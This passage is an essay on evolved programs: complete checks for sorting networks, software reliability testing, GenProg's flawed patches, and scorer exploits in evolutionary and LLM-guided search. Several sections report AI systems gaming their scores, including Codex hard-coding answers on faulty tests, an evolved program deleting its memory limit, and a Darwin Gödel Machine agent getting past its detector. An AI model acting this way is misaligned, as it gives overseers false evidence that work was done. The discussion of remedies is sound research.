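Danny Hillis could not explain how his evolved sorting programs worked, but he told Kelly that he "would rather fly on a plane running software evolved by a program like this" than on one running software he had written himself. This preference makes sense if one can establish that a program works without knowing why, which is possible for the sorting programs but much harder for software that steers a plane.

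### Sorters and parasites

Hillis evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a list of comparisons that stays the same whatever numbers are being sorted. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order, and a shorter list is better. In 1962 Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparisons to sort 16 numbers and conjectured that this was the minimum. Other researchers got down to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green found a network with 60.

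Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, described runs with 65,536 sorting networks, each with 60 to 120 comparisons, over up to 5,000 generations. The computer scored each network by the share of test cases it sorted correctly, eliminated the lower-scoring half of the population, and let the survivors mate with their neighbors on a grid. The best network had 65 comparisons, the same number as the best one known in 1962.

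Hillis found that the population tended to settle on a few imperfect designs, and that after a few generations nearly every network could sort most of the test cases, so the tests no longer showed which networks were better. He therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test cases, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, test cases that exposed it spread, and those networks lost their advantage. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, Hillis compared this to shrinking the small hill on which a search has got stuck.

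With parasites, the best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. Hillis had given the first generation 32 comparisons that most of the best known networks start with, although *Out of Control* credits the result to "blind dumb evolution" that started from random instructions. He had also set the minimum length at 60, so his system could have equaled Green's network but not beaten it. Nobody has since found a shorter network for 16 numbers, but mathematicians have only ruled out those with fewer than 55 comparisons, so one might exist. For larger networks, *Using Symmetry and Evolutionary Search to Minimize Sorting Networks* reports that a later evolutionary method improved on half a century of published results.

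In another part of his Web of Stories interview, *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis said he could see every line of his sorting programs but "couldn't explain how they worked" or why that sequence of instructions should sort numbers perfectly.

### A complete check

There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 different numbers, and trying them all would take about eight months at a million tests per second. But according to the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every string of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such strings, and testing them all at the same rate takes less than a tenth of a second.

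To see why the principle holds, suppose a network wrongly puts a 7 before a 4. If we replace every number above 4 in the input with 1 and all the others with 0, the ones and zeros end up where the original numbers did, because the network reacts only to which of two numbers is larger. The output then has a 1 before a 0, so the network also fails on a string of zeros and ones. If it fails on none of these strings, it can't make such a mistake with any numbers.

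The check has to include every string. For example, a network for three numbers can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. This network sorts all eight strings of 0s and 1s. Without the last comparison, it still sorts seven of them but turns 110 into 101.

Whoever runs this check needs to know how sorting networks work in general, but nothing about the particular network. So Matthias's claim that the creator of evolved software cannot check it for errors is false for Hillis's networks, even though Hillis understood them as little as Matthias would expect.

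A complete check is also possible for some other evolved results. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications is correct if 4,096 coefficients have the right values, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the result. In the polynomial problem, a seven-node program made from +, \*, x and 1 has four leaves, so it computes a polynomial of degree four at most. Two different polynomials of that kind agree at four points at most, so a program that gives the right answer at five points is right everywhere, provided the arithmetic is exact. This argument fails if the primitives include sine or protected division, so the choice of primitives also affects how easily people can check a program.

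### Why most software allows no such check

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take 585 years. Even sorting networks with 64 inputs are impossible to check this way. Many programs also keep information from one input to the next, so tests have to cover sequences of inputs. A control program that runs for ten hours and reads its sensors ten times per second receives a sequence of 360,000 inputs.

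It is also easy to see whether a list is in order, but for other programs it can be hard to say what the right output is. To judge a flight control program, someone has to decide how the plane should respond to each combination of speed, altitude and gusts, and nothing like the zero-one principle reduces these combinations to a manageable number.

Hillis planned to evolve programs that steer a plane while parasites tried to make them crash. He argued that the surviving programs would have been tested ruthlessly. Such tests would probably find many faults that ordinary tests miss. But the parasites could create only situations that the simulator can represent, and nobody could infer from a program's survival how often it would fail in service.

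### What a series of successful tests can show

Suppose a program fails on one run in 1,000. Its chance of completing 3,000 independent runs without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and a less reliable program has an even smaller chance. If a program does complete 3,000 such runs without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same number of runs for 95 percent confidence, and 4,600 for 99 percent. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

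These numbers hold only if the testers notice every failure and future inputs have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a certain combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail there regularly, even though the two sets of inputs are otherwise identical.

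In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. That developer had at least tried to avoid the dependency, but nobody does so for evolved code unless they build that goal into the fitness function. Thompson's circuit, for example, turned out to depend on the chip's temperature.

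With evolved software, it also matters whether the tests were used to select the program. Suppose a run produces 300,000 programs, each of which fails 1 percent of the time. Any one of them would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests, but about 13 will pass them all by luck. If a program had been chosen before testing, passing all 1,000 would show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was below 0.3 percent. The 13 that passed fail more than three times as often. Actual evolution makes the problem worse because each generation builds on whatever helped the last one pass the tests.

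Checking an evolved program requires tests that the search did not use. PSB2 keeps back 2,000 such tests, and a program that passes them all probably fails on less than 0.15 percent of similar inputs. But if people try evolved programs on the same unseen tests until one passes, they are using those tests for selection and need new ones. A program that evolves in use also needs new tests, because one version's good record is not evidence that the next will work.

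### Flight software

Such tests fall far short of establishing the reliability that people demand of flight software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a sound estimate requires more than one.

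Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways around this. One is to record how the failure rate drops as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate from the trend. In an experiment with one program, the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

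Another way is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Calculating the failure rate this way assumes that the versions fail independently, which experiments can't confirm at such low rates. One could easily evolve several versions too, but any mistake in the fitness function would probably affect them all.

Slow systems need less testing time. If a program handles one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.32 years of testing. Flight controls, by contrast, handle ten or more inputs per second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that reliability is measurable in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all.

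All of this applies to hand-written software too, which helps Hillis's argument, since he was only comparing evolved software with his own. But engineers don't rely on testing alone. Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evidence is rarely enough, and that assessors usually also need to know how the software is built and how well it meets its requirements. Designers can supply much of this knowledge about software they designed. If a program evolved, somebody has to work it out afterwards, and Hillis couldn't do that even for a program that was just a list of 61 comparisons.

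### GenProg and its patches

Automatic bug repair has tested this problem on real software. GenProg, a system that Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and their colleagues developed, starts from a program written in C and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It proceeds as follows:

1. It records which statements run during which tests. A statement that runs only in failing tests gets a weight of 1, one that runs in both kinds gets 0.1, and one that never runs gets 0.
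2. It creates a population of patches, which are lists of edits. It chooses the places to edit at random according to the weights. An edit deletes a statement, inserts another one before it or replaces it, and any new statement is a copy from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each patch by the tests that the patched program passes. The tests that failed originally count double.
4. It selects parents in tournaments. For crossover, it joins two lists of edits and drops each edit with a probability of one half. Then it mutates the results.
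5. It stops when a patched program passes every test, or when time runs out.

In 2012, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in eight open-source programs totalling 5.1 million lines of code, with 10,193 tests. A successful repair took 96 minutes on average. The experiment cost $403 in rented computing time, or $7.32 per successful repair.

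Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) reported that for 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patched programs gave the right outputs even for the inputs in GenProg's own tests. Some of the tests checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, which signals that it finished without an error, and a program can do that without doing any work.

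Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if it gave the right outputs for all test inputs, and correct if it removed the defect. They also examined two related systems, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE. For comparison, they built Kali, which can only remove functionality, for example by deleting code or making a function return early.

| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
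|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | | 27 | 3 |

The two correct repairs cost $403 in total, or about $200 each rather than $7.32. GenProg had produced 110 plausible patches for 18 defects, and 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. Some of the patches from the three older systems removed useful functions or opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues also repeated the GenProg runs that had led to wrong patches, using better tests, and GenProg found no patches.

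They suggest that GenProg's edits could rarely produce a correct patch, because it can only rearrange statements the program already contains, and that its score gave the search little guidance. Most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a patch that came closer to fixing the bug scored no higher until it passed that test, and selection had little basis for choosing between failed patches. GenProg, like Friedberg's machine, failed to beat a simpler method, since RSRepair's random search reportedly found patches faster.

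Other repairs exploited the way they were scored. Weimer described two of them in 2013. In one, GenProg had to fix a faulty sorting program, and the test checked only that the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the other, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers. The repaired program deleted that file and produced no output, so the test found no difference.

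The first case shows that the complete check for sorting networks depends heavily on the networks' limits. A sorting network can only swap numbers, not lose them, so checking their order is enough. An ordinary program can do many other things with a list, and the test would have had to rule them out.

In an earlier experiment, programmers maintained code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues think this is plausible because most of the patches were simple deletions. A deletion is easy to understand but may still be wrong, whereas Hillis's networks were correct but hard to explain.

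### Repair after 2015

Smith, Barr and colleagues tested GenProg and a similar tool on 998 bugs in small programs, using one set of tests to create the patches and another to judge them. The patches often overfitted, meaning they passed the first set but broke something that only the second set covered. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) found that wrong patches that pass all the tests are typically far more numerous than correct ones. A system that returns the first patch that passes will therefore usually return a wrong one, unless it has other information about which patches are likely to be right.

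Prophet, a later system, got such information from patches that people had written for other projects. It learned which features successful patches tend to have and tried the most promising candidates first. According to Qi and colleagues, it correctly fixed 14 of the 105 defects, compared with GenProg's two. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), GenProg's developers write that many of their design decisions mattered less than showing that useful patches could be generated automatically at all.

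Language models can draw on far more human code than Prophet did, but researchers still don't treat passing tests as proof that a patch is correct. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) classes a patch that passes all the tests as only plausible. Two of the study's researchers read each plausible patch and counted it as correct only if it was equivalent to the developers' own fix. The researchers also told the models which function contained the bug, which a user could not always do.

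This procedure works for research because a correct patch already exists for comparison. For a new bug, a reviewer has to use the code and the program's purpose to judge whether the patch is right. So in program repair, people have mostly gone back to understanding the patches, which is feasible as long as they are short.

### Evolution with proofs

A computer can sometimes prove that a program meets a specification for all inputs, instead of running it on examples. A tool called a solver searches for an input on which the program violates the specification, and either finds one or proves that there is none. Krzysztof Krawiec and his colleagues built this into GP in 2017. In their method, a candidate that passes all the current tests goes to a solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, that input becomes a new test and evolution continues. If not, the program is finished.

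For example, a solver could find that the polynomial program with the extra product (x + 1)x(x − 1)(x − 2) is wrong at x = 3. Once this value is among the tests, the program no longer gets a perfect score. Like Hillis's parasites, the solver finds cases where programs fail, but it can also show that none remain.

Model checking is useful for programs that run side by side. Suppose two programs share a printer. They must never print at the same time, and each must eventually get its turn. If each program has ten instructions and they share three yes-or-no variables, the system has at most 10 × 10 × 2³ = 800 states. A model checker can examine all of them and every step between them. In 2007, Colin Johnson used a model checker in a fitness function, scoring each program by the number of properties the checker confirmed. A year later, Gal Katz and Doron Peled reported using this approach to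 evolve new solutions to the problem of sharing a resource.

These methods don't scale easily. Adding a 32-bit counter to the printer example multiplies the number of possible states by about four billion. A solver may also run out of time without an answer. A proof gives only a yes or no, which is poor guidance for evolution. Researchers therefore award credit for each property a program satisfies or each test it passes.

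The other way is to write a proof in a formal language and have a small, trusted program check every step. The proof may be long and unreadable, and it doesn't matter who or what produced it. Language models have made this more practical because they can propose proofs as well as programs. A reviewer has to trust the checker and read the specification, but doesn't have to follow the evolved code.

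Someone still has to write the specification, and a mistake in it has the same effect as a mistake in a test. For example, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet the formal specification "the output is in order". A specification for sorting must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. These two conditions are much easier to read than most sorting programs, which makes sorting a good candidate for proof. It is harder to specify everything a passenger expects of an autopilot.

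### What safety certification asks for

Because tests can't establish the required reliability, safety standards rely largely on how people develop the software. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets a reliability target for each safety function. It recommends development methods but doesn't require developers to demonstrate that the software reaches its share of the target. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this odd and know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated such software's reliability. Ashmore warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

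The main standard for aviation software is DO-178C. Developers break down what the system has to do into more and more detailed requirements, until a programmer can write code directly from them. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement. They derive the tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code shouldn't be there.

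Evolved code can meet some of these demands. If it was evolved before release, its text is fixed, so engineers can run the required tests and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. A supplement to the standard also accepts formal proofs in place of some tests.

Tracing code to requirements is harder. Suppose an evolved program contains padding such as `(* (- x x) B)`. The tests may exercise all of B, so the measurements show no problem, but no requirement calls for B. Engineers can remove such padding once they notice it. In the spirals program, they would have to justify each sine and comparison, and passing the tests wouldn't do that. They could write the detailed requirements afterwards to match the code, but they would first have to work out what each part does.

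Tracing requirements to code would have caught many of GenProg's bad patches. If a patch deletes a security check that no test covers, the tests still pass, but no code matches the requirement for that check any more.

A computer could do part of the tracing for Hillis's network by removing one comparison at a time and running all 65,536 tests on what is left, about four million tests in all. If every shortened network failed at least one test, an assessor would know that every comparison is necessary for sorting, but not what each one contributes. The certifying authority would have to decide whether that satisfies a standard written for human programmers.

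A program that evolves while in use is much further from meeting these demands, because the evidence applies to only one version and any change to the code requires new verification. Engineers can instead certify a simple, fixed program that limits what the evolving one may do. Google's scheduler works similarly, in that its evolved formula only ranks machines that other code has approved, although that formula is fixed.

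## Does selection deliver what the designer wanted or what the designer measured?

The computer selects programs by their scores, which only stand in for what the designer wants. A program can therefore earn a high score without doing the task, as happened when GenProg's empty list passed a sorting test. Such a program is a scorer exploit, and a tournament compares it with real solutions by score alone.

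Exploits are also often easier to find than correct programs. In the polynomial problem, the program `1` passed the two-point test. It is one of two programs with a single node, so a random draw at that size finds it half the time, whereas a random draw among seven-node programs finds a correct program one time in 32.

### How an exploit takes over

Suppose a population of 1,000 programs contains one exploit that scores 100, while none of the others scores above 90. Each parent is the winner of a tournament of three, and for simplicity each child is a copy of its parent. The exploit wins every tournament it enters, so another program can become a parent only if the computer draws no exploit at all. If those other programs make up a share g of the population, their expected share in the next generation is about g³. Starting from g = 0.999, the exploit spreads like this:

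| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits per 1,000 programs | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 78 | 216 | 518 | 888 | 999 |

The size of its lead makes no difference here. An exploit that scored 90.1 would spread just as fast.

In a real run, though, there is a 5 percent chance that the computer never draws the original exploit, which then dies out. Crossover and mutation can also break it. If half of its children lose the exploit, its share levels off at about 38 percent, but the run still ends with an exploit because the computer returns the program with the highest score.

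### Falling towers and other stories

For years, researchers shared stories about such results mostly in talks and conversation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, told by the people involved.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, along with the networks that moved their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movements. Instead he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some with a somersault, because the top of a tall body moves fast as it falls. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

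Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. At first he scored each creature by the greatest height its center of gravity reached, and some did well by being tall and standing still. He then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. This produced a creature with a few heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole, which toppled head first so that its foot swung up into the air. According to the scores, its jumps were almost ten times better than before, and Krcah discovered the trick only when he watched one.

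Robert Feldt's case from 1997 involves software closer to the kind Hillis said he would trust with his life. Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes on the cable that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier. High forces on the plane and pilot lowered a program's score. He expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.

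Charles Ofria worked with self-copying programs that copied faster if they performed certain tasks. For one experiment, he wanted to stop them from getting faster. After every mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the normal environment. Programs then evolved that performed the useful tasks only some of the time, so a mutant had a fair chance of looking slow during its test and copying faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

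Lehman and colleagues collected these accounts by writing to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and chose the "greatest hits". The collection is good evidence that exploits turn up in very different systems, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened and the selection favored good stories. It also favored exploits that somebody had noticed. Krcah's and Feldt's scores were implausibly good, but an exploit that improved a score by 3 percent might have gone unnoticed. Researchers also tend to fix such problems and leave them out of their papers, which would make exploits look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected, but this is an informed impression, since they had no way to count.

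### Counting exploits in 600 runs

Systems that use a language model to propose changes usually keep complete logs, so researchers can count outcomes across runs. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) examined 600 runs by three such systems on five tasks, with 40 runs per system on each task and 200 iterations per run. They then checked whether the best program from each run had actually done its job.

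| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that sends no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that understates its own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A server that answers 2 percent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

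In transaction scheduling, a program has to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them, and it scored about five times as much as the best programs the model wrote without evolution. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. These programs descended from a single discovery, as in the example with 1,000 programs.

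Even three exploits in 120 runs can be a problem, because people usually make many runs and keep the best result. If one run in 40 ends in an exploit, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit about 64 percent of the time. The rate was much higher for PRISM, a scheduler for language-model servers, but Oved and colleagues checked the share of requests answered and removed the bad programs before the comparison.

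The audit reduced evolution's apparent advantage. Before it, a system called AdaEvolve beat independent sampling on transaction scheduling by a factor of 5.06. Afterwards the factor was 1.02. Oved and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. An evolutionary proposal uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt because its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal tokens and without the exploits, evolution was ahead by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly behind in one. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that no three form a very small triangle.

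These margins probably understate what evolution can do, because the comparison stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When the team repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage was 30 percent, and all 118 winning schedules they checked contained every transaction. Because results depend on the model, one can't infer a fixed exploit rate for a task, let alone for evolution in general.

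### A missing slice and an idle 97 percent

An exploit can be an ordinary bug. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model caches data about every token, and the program decides which tokens' data to keep. Each program's score depended on how well the model could still answer questions.

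Suppose four tokens have importance scores of 5, 9, 2 and 7, and there is room for two. A standard function arranges their positions so that the two best come last, and the code `[-k:]` keeps only those two. In two of four runs, a mutation had removed `[-k:]`, so the program kept every token and the model did as well as with no compression, scoring 95.6. Poudel and colleagues restored the code and tested both programs with 88 percent of the cache discarded. The programs then scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best existing method in that test scored 70.6.

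Any programmer might make this mistake but would probably notice that the program saved no memory. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens the program kept, so the mistake produced the winning program.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a load balancer that failed in a similar way. Some language models consist of many smaller networks called experts, and the program had to spread their work evenly over a group of processors. One candidate balanced the load very well by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. The remaining few were presumably easy to balance.

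### Which remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to state what a valid output must contain and reject any output that doesn't comply. Poudel and colleagues now require exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none out of range, though for methods that keep tokens in whole blocks, the blocks may determine the count. Cheng and colleagues required at least one copy of every expert. The circle-packing and Heilbronn scorers already had such checks, and none of their 240 winners was an exploit.

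Selection delivers what the designer wanted as long as somebody thinks of every requirement. When William Punch helped physicists search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, evolution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, and the next result broke a different physical law. They then gave up on the collaboration.

The treatment of invalid programs also matters. Cheng and colleagues advise giving them a reduced score instead of zero, because they may contain useful ideas. But even with its score halved, the three-transaction schedule would have scored about two and a half times as high as the best alternative. If invalid programs can stay in the population, the penalty has to outweigh anything they could gain by breaking the rules.

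Another remedy is to restrict which code the model may change. Cheng and colleagues saw more and subtler exploits when the model could rewrite whole files. One rewrite deleted the variable that held the memory limit, and the new program caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit. If the model could have edited only marked passages, it could not have deleted the variable.

However, the marks protect code only if the system enforces them. For a later run of 1,500 iterations, Poudel and colleagues put the code that selects tokens outside the editable passage. They assumed that this protected it, but OpenEvolve, the open-source system they used, applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt didn't mention the marks. At iteration 1073 the top-scoring program was a real solution, with a score of 90.7. At iteration 1264 an edit to the code they had meant to protect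 removed `[-k:]` again. The resulting program scored 95.6 and became the top-scoring one, and the search did not keep the real solution.

Even a working lock prevents only changes to the code around the program. It wouldn't stop a scheduler from returning three transactions. It may also exclude good ideas, so Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

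Hidden tests are good at catching programs that have memorized the visible answers, but they help much less when the scorer omits a requirement. A scheduler that drops 297 transactions on the visible tests will drop transactions on the hidden ones too, and the same scorer will again give it a high score.

The best evidence on hidden tests comes from coding agents that were not evolved. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents 154 programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them. On the problems with sound tests, no program with hard-coded answers passed all the hidden tests. But three programs that used shortcuts passed both the visible and the hidden tests, because neither set covered the cases where the shortcuts fail.

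Nine of the problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the other 145. Faulty tests can leave cheating as the only way to pass, so correcting the tests may do more good than hiding some of them.

Re-running only the winners takes little computation. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it was about to become the best valid one in its run, which meant about six programs per run instead of 200. But the re-run has to measure something the first test left out, such as the number of transactions scheduled, or it will repeat the error. In the Cloudcast task, which is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions, the simulator took prices from the submitted plan, so a plan that understated its price got the same false price every time. To catch this, the team had to compare the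 network described in the plan with the real one. The exploit had increased one system's lead over independent sampling only from 5 to 8 percent, so the score alone would hardly have made anyone suspicious.

### A second agent as reviewer

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a remedy that doesn't require anyone to list the loopholes. In the paper's system, Vesper, one agent writes a program, the evaluator scores it, and a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it really solves the problem. Programs that the second agent rejects can't become parents.

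The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. No radius can exceed 0.5, so the total can't exceed 13, but without the reviewer some programs scored more than ten billion. The reviewer flagged 16.6 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 7.8 percent in another, but none of the weaker model's programs.

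Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that review helped the stronger model, but their best scores don't show this. When they skipped review and discarded scores above 3 afterwards, the best remaining program reached 2.63599 in both settings. With review, the best programs reached 2.63599 and 2.63110. The weaker model did worse with review, which used part of the budget and found nothing. They made only two runs in each setting and didn't measure how often the reviewer was wrong. The circle-packing scorer that Oved and colleagues used checked each arrangement directly and let no exploit through. Their systems used a different model and gave it less freedom, so the comparison is loose, but when a task's rules are this easy to state, I expect a few lines of checking code to catch most of what a reviewer would.

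A reviewer should be more useful when nobody can write down the rules. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues found that most model judges made few mistakes on problems whose tests were sound, but they had only 12 confirmed cases of misbehavior to check the judges against.

But a reviewer that decides which programs may have offspring is part of the selection process, like Ofria's test environment. Programs that get past it will spread, even if they only look sound to it. One Darwin Gödel Machine agent got past its detector this way. It would be safer to keep at least one check out of the selection process and apply it only to the program that people intend to use.

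Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but they base this on two models and one task. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in the exploit rate over time across all the models they tested, and the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They point out, however, that newer models may instead cheat on problems harder than those in the benchmark.

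### What a designer can foresee

The stories in the Lehman collection seem obvious in hindsight. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias and ask them to believe that the researchers really were surprised. Krcah's case supports them, because he was building on Sims's work with falling creatures and had just corrected one loophole himself, yet still didn't expect the next one.

Designers can't reasonably be expected to predict a particular exploit, but they can much more easily predict that there will be one somewhere. In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues reported that a Cloudcast program had cut its costs by 90 percent by not sending some of the data. In October 2026, Oved and colleagues, who took the Cloudcast task from the same research group, found that the scorer accepted plans that sent no data at all, although a loophole of this kind had already been published for the same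 task.

A designer can also guard against an exploit without knowing about it in advance. They can check the winning program's output, ask an expert whether it makes sense, and treat a sudden jump in the score as a probable fault in the scorer. These precautions won't catch everything, and might well have missed the understated Cloudcast prices.

This matters for Matthias's argument because blame usually requires foreseeability, and whether this failure was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Hardly anyone would have foreseen a scheduler that places three transactions and stops. But a designer in 2026 who selects programs by a score has good reason to expect that some will score well without doing what the designer wanted, and here the designer could have discovered the problem by counting the transactions in a single schedule.

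## What does calling programs organisms lead people to expect about control?

Koza, Hillis and the developers of AlphaEvolve all gave their programs a task and scored the results. Since the 1950s, a few researchers have tried something closer to biology, setting up numbers or programs that copied themselves inside a computer. Those that made more copies became more common, whether or not they were useful to anybody. These experiments did a lot to suggest that evolved software is alive in some sense, and that its makers must therefore expect to lose control of it.

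### Two early universes

In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to study how simple particles might have combined into the first living things. As the programmer Frederick Stahl explains in *1960* (2013), Barricelli's world consisted of 512 cells, each either empty or containing a number. Fixed rules determined where each number went in the next generation and when the computer copied it. A number could multiply only if certain other numbers were present, so groups of numbers that enabled one another to multiply could spread. After Barricelli adjusted the rules, some groups came to dominate the memory, but evolution always stalled at a modest level of complexity.

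Barricelli's numbers contained no instructions, so the rules did all the copying. In 1960 Stahl, then a graduate student at Wayne State University, wrote a program that copied itself. It ran in a ring of 1,350 memory locations, about half of which Stahl filled with random numbers that served as food. The program took up 32 locations and moved around the ring, counting the numbers it ran over. When the count matched its own length, it began to write a copy of itself into the locations it left behind, and the computer occasionally put a random digit into the copy. A control program, which Stahl named the Right Hand of God, ran the instructions of each living program in turn. A program "died" when the control program came to a zero or an unknown instruction in it.

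Stahl made only one full run, which took about an hour and a half. The first program produced a second, then began another copy. The second program overwrote that half-finished copy and then the first program itself. It was a mutant that could not reproduce, so it went on moving and eating alone. Stahl thought the memory was far too small for evolution. He also calculated that the best mutation rate would be about two random digits per thousand. At that rate, a little under half the copies of a 320-digit program would be changed.

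In a paper he wrote in 1961, Stahl observed that he was the god of this universe in the common meaning of the word. He could stop it, inspect or change any part of it, and start it again. But he had very little control over the outcome and couldn't make it evolve.

### How Tierra worked

Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked in the rain forests of Costa Rica, got much further with a system called Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that selection by a designer's criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, because programs that evolve freely will find ways to exploit one another that no designer would think of. So Tierra has no fitness function. It began with a single program of 80 instructions, or 80 bytes, which Ray had written by hand and called the ancestor. The ancestor did nothing but reproduce:

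1. It found its own beginning and end and calculated its length.
2. It reserved a free block of memory of the same length.
3. It copied its instructions into the block one by one.
4. It released the copy as a separate program, which then received its own share of the computer's time.

The memory, which Ray called the soup, had room for 60,000 instructions. When it was 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete programs. It generally deleted the oldest first, but a program's errors moved it up the queue, and instructions it executed successfully delayed its deletion.

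Tierra created variation by deliberately introducing errors. According to Hayles's *Narratives of Artificial Life*, it flipped a random bit once in every 10,000 executed instructions and miscopied one instruction in every 1,000 to 2,500. At those rates, 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's copies would contain a copying error.

In most machine code, such errors are nearly always fatal. One reason is that a jump instruction gives the numerical address of another part of the program, and a wrong address can lead anywhere. Ray based his solution on molecules, which bind when their shapes fit. In Tierra, a jump instruction comes with a short pattern, such as 0001, and the computer continues at the nearest place with the opposite pattern, 1110. If a mutation changes the pattern, the computer looks for a different match and may find one in another program.

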